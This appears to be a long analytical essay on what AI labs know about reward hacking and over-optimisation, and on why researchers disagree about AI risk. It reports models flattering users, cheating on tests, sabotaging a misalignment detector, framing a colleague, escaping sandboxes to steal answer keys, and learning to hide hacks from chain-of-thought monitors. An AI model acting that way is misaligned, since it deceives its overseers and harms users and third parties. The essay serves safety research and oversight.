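Much of the research on the danger of maximising a metric comes from the labs. Metric maximisation is therefore a good test of what their staff recognise, because a company cannot easily claim to be unaware of its own papers, though it can still fail to act on them.

### Early descriptions

Dario Amodei wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with colleagues at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere. The paper describes how a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might make more of them. In a real case it cites, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. The paper names Goodhart's law as one source of such reward hacking. Because examples had turned up in so many fields, Amodei and his colleagues expected the problem to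 become more common as agents grew more complex.

Two years later, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training AI on a learned model of what people want. They distinguished exploiting a flaw in the reward from tampering with the process that computes it. A better reward model could in principle remove the flaws, but they called the question of whether this would work in practice "possibly the greatest weakness" of their proposal.

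David Krueger also co-wrote a mathematical treatment, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising a model's expected score on it can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that if a model may follow any policy, including random ones, an imperfect proxy can be unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that it gives everything the same score and a model can learn nothing from it.

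The proof shows that a harmful way to raise the score exists, but training may never find it. Experiments are needed to measure how much harm training does in practice.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton did that experiment at OpenAI and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Training a model on a proxy and repeatedly asking people whether its answers are really improving takes a very large number of human judgements. The researchers therefore replaced the people with a large reward model, a neural network that scores answers, and treated its scores as the truth. They used 100,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models, which served as the proxies.

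Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a proxy. A language model writes n answers to the same question, and the answer with the highest proxy score becomes the output. A larger n means stronger optimisation against the proxy.

To measure how far this moves the model from its original behaviour, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(x) log [π(x) / π₀(x)]

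The sum runs over all possible answers x. π(x) is the probability that the optimised model gives answer x, π₀(x) is the probability that the original model gives it, and the logarithm is the natural one. If the two models behave identically, the KL divergence is 0. If optimisation ruled out half of the original model's answers and doubled the probability of the rest, it would be log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

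KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues defined d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that the true reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The original model's reward is set to 0. The constant α represents the early improvement, and β represents how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both depend on the proxy.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, R(d) = d − 0.25d². The true reward rises to a peak of 1 at d = 2, where the slope, 1 − 0.5d, is 0, and falls back to 0 at d = 4.

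| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table. Anyone who saw only that score would conclude that choosing from 24 million answers was best, although the chosen answer would on average be no better than the model's first.

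The researchers worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the formula became R(d) = d(α − β log d). The true reward again rose and then fell, but the model had to move much further from its starting point before this happened.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the amount of data. Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences. They used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the truth.

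The 2022 experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because its "true" reward was itself a model of human judgement and so could not capture cases where people approve of an answer that isn't what they want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", published by OpenAI researchers in October 2022, connects over-optimisation with the danger of misalignment in more powerful systems. It cites Omohundro's work on instrumental drives among the reasons to expect such misalignment, and it refers to arguments that the outcome could be catastrophic.

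### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By OpenAI's count, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can also favour agreeable answers.

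OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A metric also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who had the new version with those of other users. This test and the automated tests gave good results, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like the model, and later described the decision as "the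 wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries investigated the decision for the *New York Times* in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, which Khaleej Times republished. They reported that OpenAI narrowed many candidate updates to a handful and tested them on users. Four employees said that users preferred one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

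This resembles best-of-n sampling, except that the choice is between whole models instead of answers. Choosing from a handful of models applies little optimisation pressure, so most of the flattery probably came from training, but the test gave managers false confidence in the result.

Accounts of the warning differ. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, which would mean they noticed a problem they could not quite name. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising the *Times* investigation, says that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had found HH too sycophantic, and that managers approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. In both accounts, people at the company noticed something the metrics had not captured, and managers gave the metrics more weight.

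OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics looked good. A sycophancy score is another proxy metric, but it should stay useful for longer if OpenAI uses it only for testing, not training.

The company could undo this failure within about a day, and the argument for iterative deployment depends on failures being reversible in this way. The episode is therefore weak evidence about catastrophic failures, but it shows that a company which had published research on over-optimisation could still misjudge an ordinary example of it.

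### When cheating spreads

A flattering chatbot does roughly what it was rewarded for. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying effect, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They describe the method as follows.

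1. The researchers taught a model ways to cheat, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on invented articles and blog posts about them.
2. They trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program with a signal for success before the tests could run.
3. Once the model was cheating regularly, they tested how it behaved elsewhere, including whether it would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague.

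When the researchers asked the model to help write code for the study, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. After training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming, so chat tests alone would have missed the problem.

Because the researchers had taught the model how to cheat, their result does not show how often this would happen in normal training. Golechha and colleagues reproduced the result only in part. Their open-weight models learned to cheat in most of the runs where the instructions described the cheats, but they did not misbehave consistently elsewhere. One of the worst chose to frame a colleague 65% of the time, yet its overall misalignment score was 12.8%. Two of the models became more misaligned after training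 on the invented documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, so cheating may not explain the whole effect.

Anthropic's later experiment used more realistic training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's production environments, which are training tasks together with the software that runs and scores them. The researchers knew that models could cheat in all 80.

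In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole passwords and attacked other companies to get an answer key, much as OpenAI's agents had done in July. Before this training, the same model never made such attacks. The researchers tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training was a plausible contributor to the summer's incidents.

The model appeared well behaved when nothing was grading it, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself. This offers some reassurance that it does not seek power for its own sake, but it also makes the problem harder to find. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critical commentary on the company's work, reports that the model's automated alignment score improved slightly after the harmful training, and that making tasks impossible raised its rate of cheating from 37% to 97%.

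Anthropic's normal training contains a much smaller share of flawed environments, and other companies' models may respond differently. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside models, found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and from imitating example answers, with reinforcement learning contributing less. The team warned against applying this finding to other models or to future versions of Gemini.

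### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often reveals a plan to cheat. An OpenAI paper warned that if developers penalise such plans during training, models under enough pressure learn to hide their intentions. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on that paper, urges developers never to train on the reasoning.

Google did so by accident, as it disclosed in October 2026 when Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described its safety work on a new model. A penalty meant for shortcuts in the model's work also affected its written reasoning. The accompanying report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

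- Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training.
- Words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the cheating got worse. If hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, would have become 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

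In a comparable run, Google withheld the reasoning from the scoring procedure, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from only one small run. At the end of the run with the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so reading its reasoning was less reliable but still useful.

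Golechha and colleagues saw something similar without penalising the reasoning directly. They used a KL penalty, a common safeguard that lowers a model's reward when it moves away from its original behaviour. With the penalty, models still learned to cheat but sometimes wrote reasoning that described an honest solution. These models also misbehaved less elsewhere, but the penalty may have made their cheating harder to see.

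Anthropic made the same mistake as Google. Although it works hard to avoid rewarding or penalising models for their reasoning, it found that faulty settings had caused this in a fraction of its training runs. According to the commentary on Anthropic's problems, several percent of all runs were affected. Two leading labs therefore knew of this danger but failed to keep it out of their training.

### Why labs still use metrics

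The over-optimisation curve helps explain why labs still train on metrics. Proxies make models better at first. In the worked example, choosing from just ten answers gave 83% of the greatest possible improvement. A lab therefore has reason to use proxies and try to stop in time, but it cannot tell from the proxy score when to stop.

Labs also have no perfect measure to use instead. People cannot judge every attempt in a large training run, and their approval is itself a proxy. An automatic test is fast and costs little to run, so it is attractive for teaching a model to program. If only one company abandoned such training, it would probably fall behind its rivals.

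So the labs try to make the metrics safer, for example by collecting fresh human judgements during training and rebuilding the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplified assumptions, dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds with a new proxy for each adds βd log k to the final true reward. With β at 0.25 and d at 2, four rounds would add about 0.69. They expected this to fail if the rounds became too short, and it would not remove errors caused by random noise in the proxy.

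In their experiment, a KL penalty kept the model from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. They compared the effect to stopping training early and cautioned that the result might depend heavily on the settings.

Anthropic has mainly tried to find and repair flawed environments. In February 2026 it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a measure of honesty.

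By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and returned the flagged ones only after repairing them. Even so, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

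Anthropic had evidence at about the same time that training could lead models to get onto the internet. *Reward Hacking*, an outside digest of the company's system card from April, says that in about 0.05% of training episodes a model tried to get round network restrictions and download data that would help it cheat, and that it succeeded in about 0.01%. At that rate, a million episodes would contain about 100 successes.

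After the summer's incidents, Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it was the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. By the end of August, most of the training had resumed with a new monitor, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review.

Another safeguard, "inoculation prompts", is meant to limit the consequences of the cheating that developers fail to prevent. During training, they tell the model that cheating is acceptable in that task. They hope that a model which cheats with permission will not learn to defy its designers more generally. A lab still needs other ways to prevent cheating.

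Qi and colleagues, who work on the problem at Anthropic, write that the industry "lacks a general solution" to reward hacking, which they expect to become harder to remove as models get smarter. Critics agree that repairing environments is worthwhile but deny that it can solve the underlying problem. The safeguards have caught real faults, but no lab has shown that they will remain effective once models are better than its reviewers at finding faults.

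### Specialists and the teams around them

Knowledge of reward hacking extends well beyond safety teams. John Schulman, who helped to measure over-optimisation in 2022, had led the 2017 paper on PPO, the reinforcement-learning method used in the 2022 experiment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide to the field, calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue, not only an alignment issue" and advises developers to record real performance separately from the training reward. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) says that reward hacking was recognised as a practical safety problem a decade earlier, with Amodei's paper. The labs' safety reports now cover it too. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has a section on "Goodharting", and Google's report has one on cheating.

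Most people who design rewards at a leading lab have therefore very likely heard of the problem. But they may regard it as a series of bugs to fix, like the guide's example of a drone that hovers near users to earn reward while its battery runs dangerously low. Anthropic's experiments show the larger danger more clearly because they link ordinary cheating in training to simulated attacks on other companies, though those attacks are still far from a takeover.

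A company's research also doesn't show what its other teams take into account. OpenAI had published the over-optimisation curve, but in 2025 the staff choosing a ChatGPT update still released the version that scored well with users. They may not have known about the research, or they may not have seen that it applied to thumbs-up ratings.

The Anthropic reviewers who dismissed correct warnings are similarly hard to interpret. Their job was to look for reward hacking, so they must have known about it. They may have been in a hurry, or they may have stopped trusting the monitor after so many false alarms. Anthropic now hopes to make the monitor more precise. Some of the people who build environments work outside the labs. The commentary on Anthropic quotes a pseudonymous poster with contacts in the data industry, who said the company had paused purchases from outside suppliers because their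 products were so faulty.

Recognition also matters less if the people who notice a problem cannot stop the work. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but at the time the company did not treat a model's personality as a reason to block a launch.

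## Whether unfamiliarity explains the doubt, and what changes minds

If AI researchers doubt the danger because they do not know the arguments for it, learning the arguments should worry them. Severin Field (2025) tested this on 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Most barely knew the more specialised concepts of AI safety, and those who knew the least about them were slightly less worried. But reading about the danger did not measurably change the experts' opinions.

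### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% took part. Two thirds of the respondents were academics. About 16% worked in industry, which would be 18 people if everyone answered the question about their job. The paper's averages are consistent with even smaller groups, of 14 industry respondents and 7 safety researchers. Since "industry" covers every kind of company, the survey provides very little evidence about the leading labs.

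Respondents rated their knowledge of four safety concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Concept | Had at most heard of it | Knew a little | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
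| Coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The 21% figure for instrumental convergence is the share of experts who knew the concept fairly well or well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives it as the share who had heard of it. At least 37% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term.

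Even with this correction, the result supports the view that many researchers have not recognised the danger. But Field asked about technical terms, and people can know an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Many were also unfamiliar with technical terms from their own field. Some 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in the theory of machine learning.

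Field also found that opinions formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation and wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks. These clusters come from correlations between answers, which would also appear if people were spread evenly along a scale from calm to worried, so they do not prove that experts form two camps.

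Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it. But 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so some of the 77% must have held that view too.

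### A weak correlation

The more familiar respondents were with instrumental convergence, the less they tended to think the risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Differences in familiarity therefore account for about 5% of the variation in opinion (the correlation squared). With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.40 to −0.05.

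Ignorance may cause some of the doubt, but a researcher who already thinks AGI is a century off also has little reason to read about controlling it.

The safety researchers in the sample could also produce most of the correlation by themselves. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the project, and they had chosen to work on a danger that worried them. Suppose they make up 8% of the sample and rate their familiarity 2.3 points higher than everyone else does, while familiarity makes no difference to opinion within either group. Field's averages put them about 1.7 points lower on whether the risks are overstated. With standard deviations of 1.35 for familiarity and 1.19 for opinion, the correlation across the whole sample would be

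r = −(0.08 × 0.92 × 2.3 × 1.7) / (1.35 × 1.19) ≈ −0.18.

The 2.3-point gap and the 1.35 are assumptions, and the other numbers come from the survey. In this example, teaching an ordinary researcher the concept would change nothing. Calculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show how close the example is to the truth.

Knowing the concept doesn't always remove the doubt either. Of the respondents who knew instrumental convergence well, 29% still believed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others. That 29% is only about seven people, but they had apparently met the argument and rejected it.

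### The reading experiment

Field's survey also contained an experiment, which is better evidence about causes. Each respondent rated nine statements about AI, read a short excerpt chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The four readings were:

- Stuart Russell's summary of the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals;
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a famous warning that concentrates on other technologies;
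- a dramatic scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as a baseline.

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, though finding a text convincing did not noticeably change their beliefs.

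Only 87 people continued past the reading to the final part, about 22 per excerpt, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The excerpts also took less than five minutes to read, whereas Yampolskiy's claim is about studying the literature, which involves far more reading.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Only the study's experiment could have shown this directly, and its results gave the idea little support. Some readers objected to the substance of what they read. One compared an argument from growing computing power to assuming that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person.

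### Conversations with 97 researchers

Longer conversations seem to have had more effect. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, choosing nearly all of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* describes how Gates presented arguments for the danger and discussed the researchers' objections.

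About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 of them called the argument valid, including 30 who had not heard of AI alignment before.

Others heard the same explanation and rejected it. Some said developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch faults before release. Some replied that people's goals conflict too. Researchers also disagreed about whether a capable system would try to avoid being switched off. The most common objection was that designers would choose an objective that gave the system no incentive to do so.

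Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 12 people) had done something new at work because of it. Oddly, none of those 12 had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to persuade researchers, but they are not directly comparable with Field's. Gates asked people whether the interview had affected them, while Field compared respondents' opinions before and after. A "lasting effect" could also mean that someone became more sceptical, and some may have said yes out of politeness to the interviewer, who was asking the question. Gates found it hard to predict who would be affected, but almost no one was concerned unless they expected AGI at all. This fits Field's survey, in which many respondents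 thought AGI was too distant to matter.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard, before and after he spoke. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

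One would expect this if arguments mainly persuade people who have not heard them before. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, most were not AI researchers, and the speaker co-wrote the study. People also answered immediately after the talk, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Before the talk, those who knew more about the subject did not give clearly higher or lower estimates than the rest, which is another reason not to equate familiarity with worry.

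### Arguments between informed people

If unfamiliarity were the main cause of disagreement, people should agree more after studying the arguments for weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice.

The larger attempt was a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters explained to each other their estimates of various existential risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though they had four months and incentives to share their best arguments.

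*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a project in which the institute brought together 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts for eight weeks in spring 2023. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times at the start.

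Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the obstacle to agreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried experts started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. Even the small change in estimates had little to do with persuasion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4 was released.

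The groups also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would judge that an AI could act autonomously in the outside world, including by resisting shutdown. The groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. That figure is an average over both possible answers, so a surprising one could move people much further.

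The institute picked people who disagreed strongly, and they may have been unusually hard to persuade. Capabilities researchers who have never thought about the subject may be more like Gates's interviewees. Scholars in other fields can be hard to persuade too. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

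Unfamiliarity therefore seems to explain part of the doubt, mostly among people who have never discussed the arguments. It explains little about why people who know the arguments still disagree.

### Technical writing

Articles by machine-learning researchers are probably the easiest way to reach their colleagues. Gates and Collin Burns compared introductions to AI safety in a 2022 pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* They asked 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it, and how informative they found it.

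Jacob Steinhardt's series on how larger systems behave differently ranked first, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by the language researcher Sam Bowman, then pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. The researchers tended to dislike the introductions by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people already worried about AI often recommend. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

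But Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. Commenters pointed out that readers may have preferred the posts because they left out the disputed part, and that an article on an unrelated subject might have won. Readers were not asked whether they had changed their minds. The study also could not separate the effect of the writing from that of the writer's reputation, which would require showing people the same text under different names.

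Choosing material this way risks reassuring researchers that "AI safety" means something they already believed. One commenter was also frightened by the idea of selecting arguments for how well they convince people instead of whether they are true. A reasonable compromise is to begin with the technical evidence and then state the disputed conclusion openly. Gates found that researchers also wanted to know about specific projects close to their own work, which general arguments do not cover.

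### Demonstrations and incidents

Researchers who distrust thought experiments may respond better to seeing a real model misbehave. Apollo Research (2024), an organisation that tests models for deception, built a demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived its users. Yoshua Bengio cited the work in a statement to a US Senate forum, and the BBC reported on it. This attention does not show that such demonstrations change sceptics' minds.

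Sceptics can object that the experimenters arranged the conditions, and if a demonstration turns out to have been heavily staged, people could distrust the next one. Publishing the full set-up and how often the failure occurred, including the runs where nothing happened, would reduce this risk.

Real incidents are harder to dismiss as staged. In the 2026 survey, conducted after the attack on Hugging Face, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though rapid progress in AI may have influenced them just as much. Some lab employees say this progress changed their outlook. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years testing what AI can do, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that the recent pace had still been "a shock".

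People can draw different lessons from the same incident, as Yann LeCun did when he blamed bad sandboxes. The greater problem is that an incident serious enough to convince everyone may do enormous harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that ended in June 2026, asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035. Some forecasters expected such events to bring in protective rules before anything worse occurred. That is plausible, but it depends on people being able to recover from the first disaster.

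### Statements and protected ways to speak

Staff statements can make it common knowledge that people at rival labs share the worry. This helps most when each lab would pause if it expected the others to, as in Game B. Nobody has yet measured whether *Pacing the Frontier* changed the mind of anyone who did not sign it. Readers may also mistake signatures on a vague statement for agreement with stronger claims than it makes.

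The survey of silence in meetings suggests that some staff keep their concerns to themselves, and protected ways to speak up would help them. Anthropic lets employees share confidential information with METR's investigators, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for discussions between employees and outside assessors. There is no good evidence yet on how much more people say under such rules. Confidential details could leak and help attackers, or a company could run the channel itself and ignore what it hears. The second risk is smaller if concerns go to an outside recipient who can publish a summary.

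### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that these tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem began much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can examine training, unreleased models and the procedures around them.

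EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore shows the information to outsiders who can publish their conclusions.

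METR soon disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

However, the public could not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). When a committee of British MPs asked about this, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give them the unredacted report because the details could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

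The formal terms of the earlier arrangement look worse, because they let Anthropic veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) altogether, though it removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. Evaluators with deeper access learn more, but they may have to keep a larger share of it secret.

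OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

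Sam Altman promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise.

A more basic criticism is that evaluators depend on the companies they judge. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors face stricter rules about such ties, though the ties do not make METR's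 findings wrong. A law that guaranteed access would address METR's lack of authority but not its social ties.

Evaluators have an advantage over campaigners in changing researchers' minds, because they can supply technical evidence from the labs' own models. They can also ask capabilities researchers what they believe. But the evaluators' programmes are only weeks old, and no one has shown that these programmes have changed any opinions. They could even make engineers more complacent, if they lead engineers to assume that someone competent is now checking.

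### Warnings and the race

Warnings about powerful AI may also encourage people to build it, because a technology that could overpower humanity sounds extremely valuable to whoever controls it. In the letter to MPs, White summarised METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. A regulator may read this finding as a reason to slow down, while a competitor may read the same finding as a reason to automate its own research.

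This objection is strongest for warnings to governments and investors. The leading labs already discuss self-improving AI and compete to build it, so telling their researchers that it may be powerful does little to intensify the race. Warning them that they might not be able to control it is different, because losing control of a system removes the benefit of building it first.

Field found some support for this distinction. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 when rating their agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who would never build it averaged 1.8. The survey cannot show whether confidence in the off switch makes people want AGI or the other way round, but it suggests that warnings should focus more on control and less on power.
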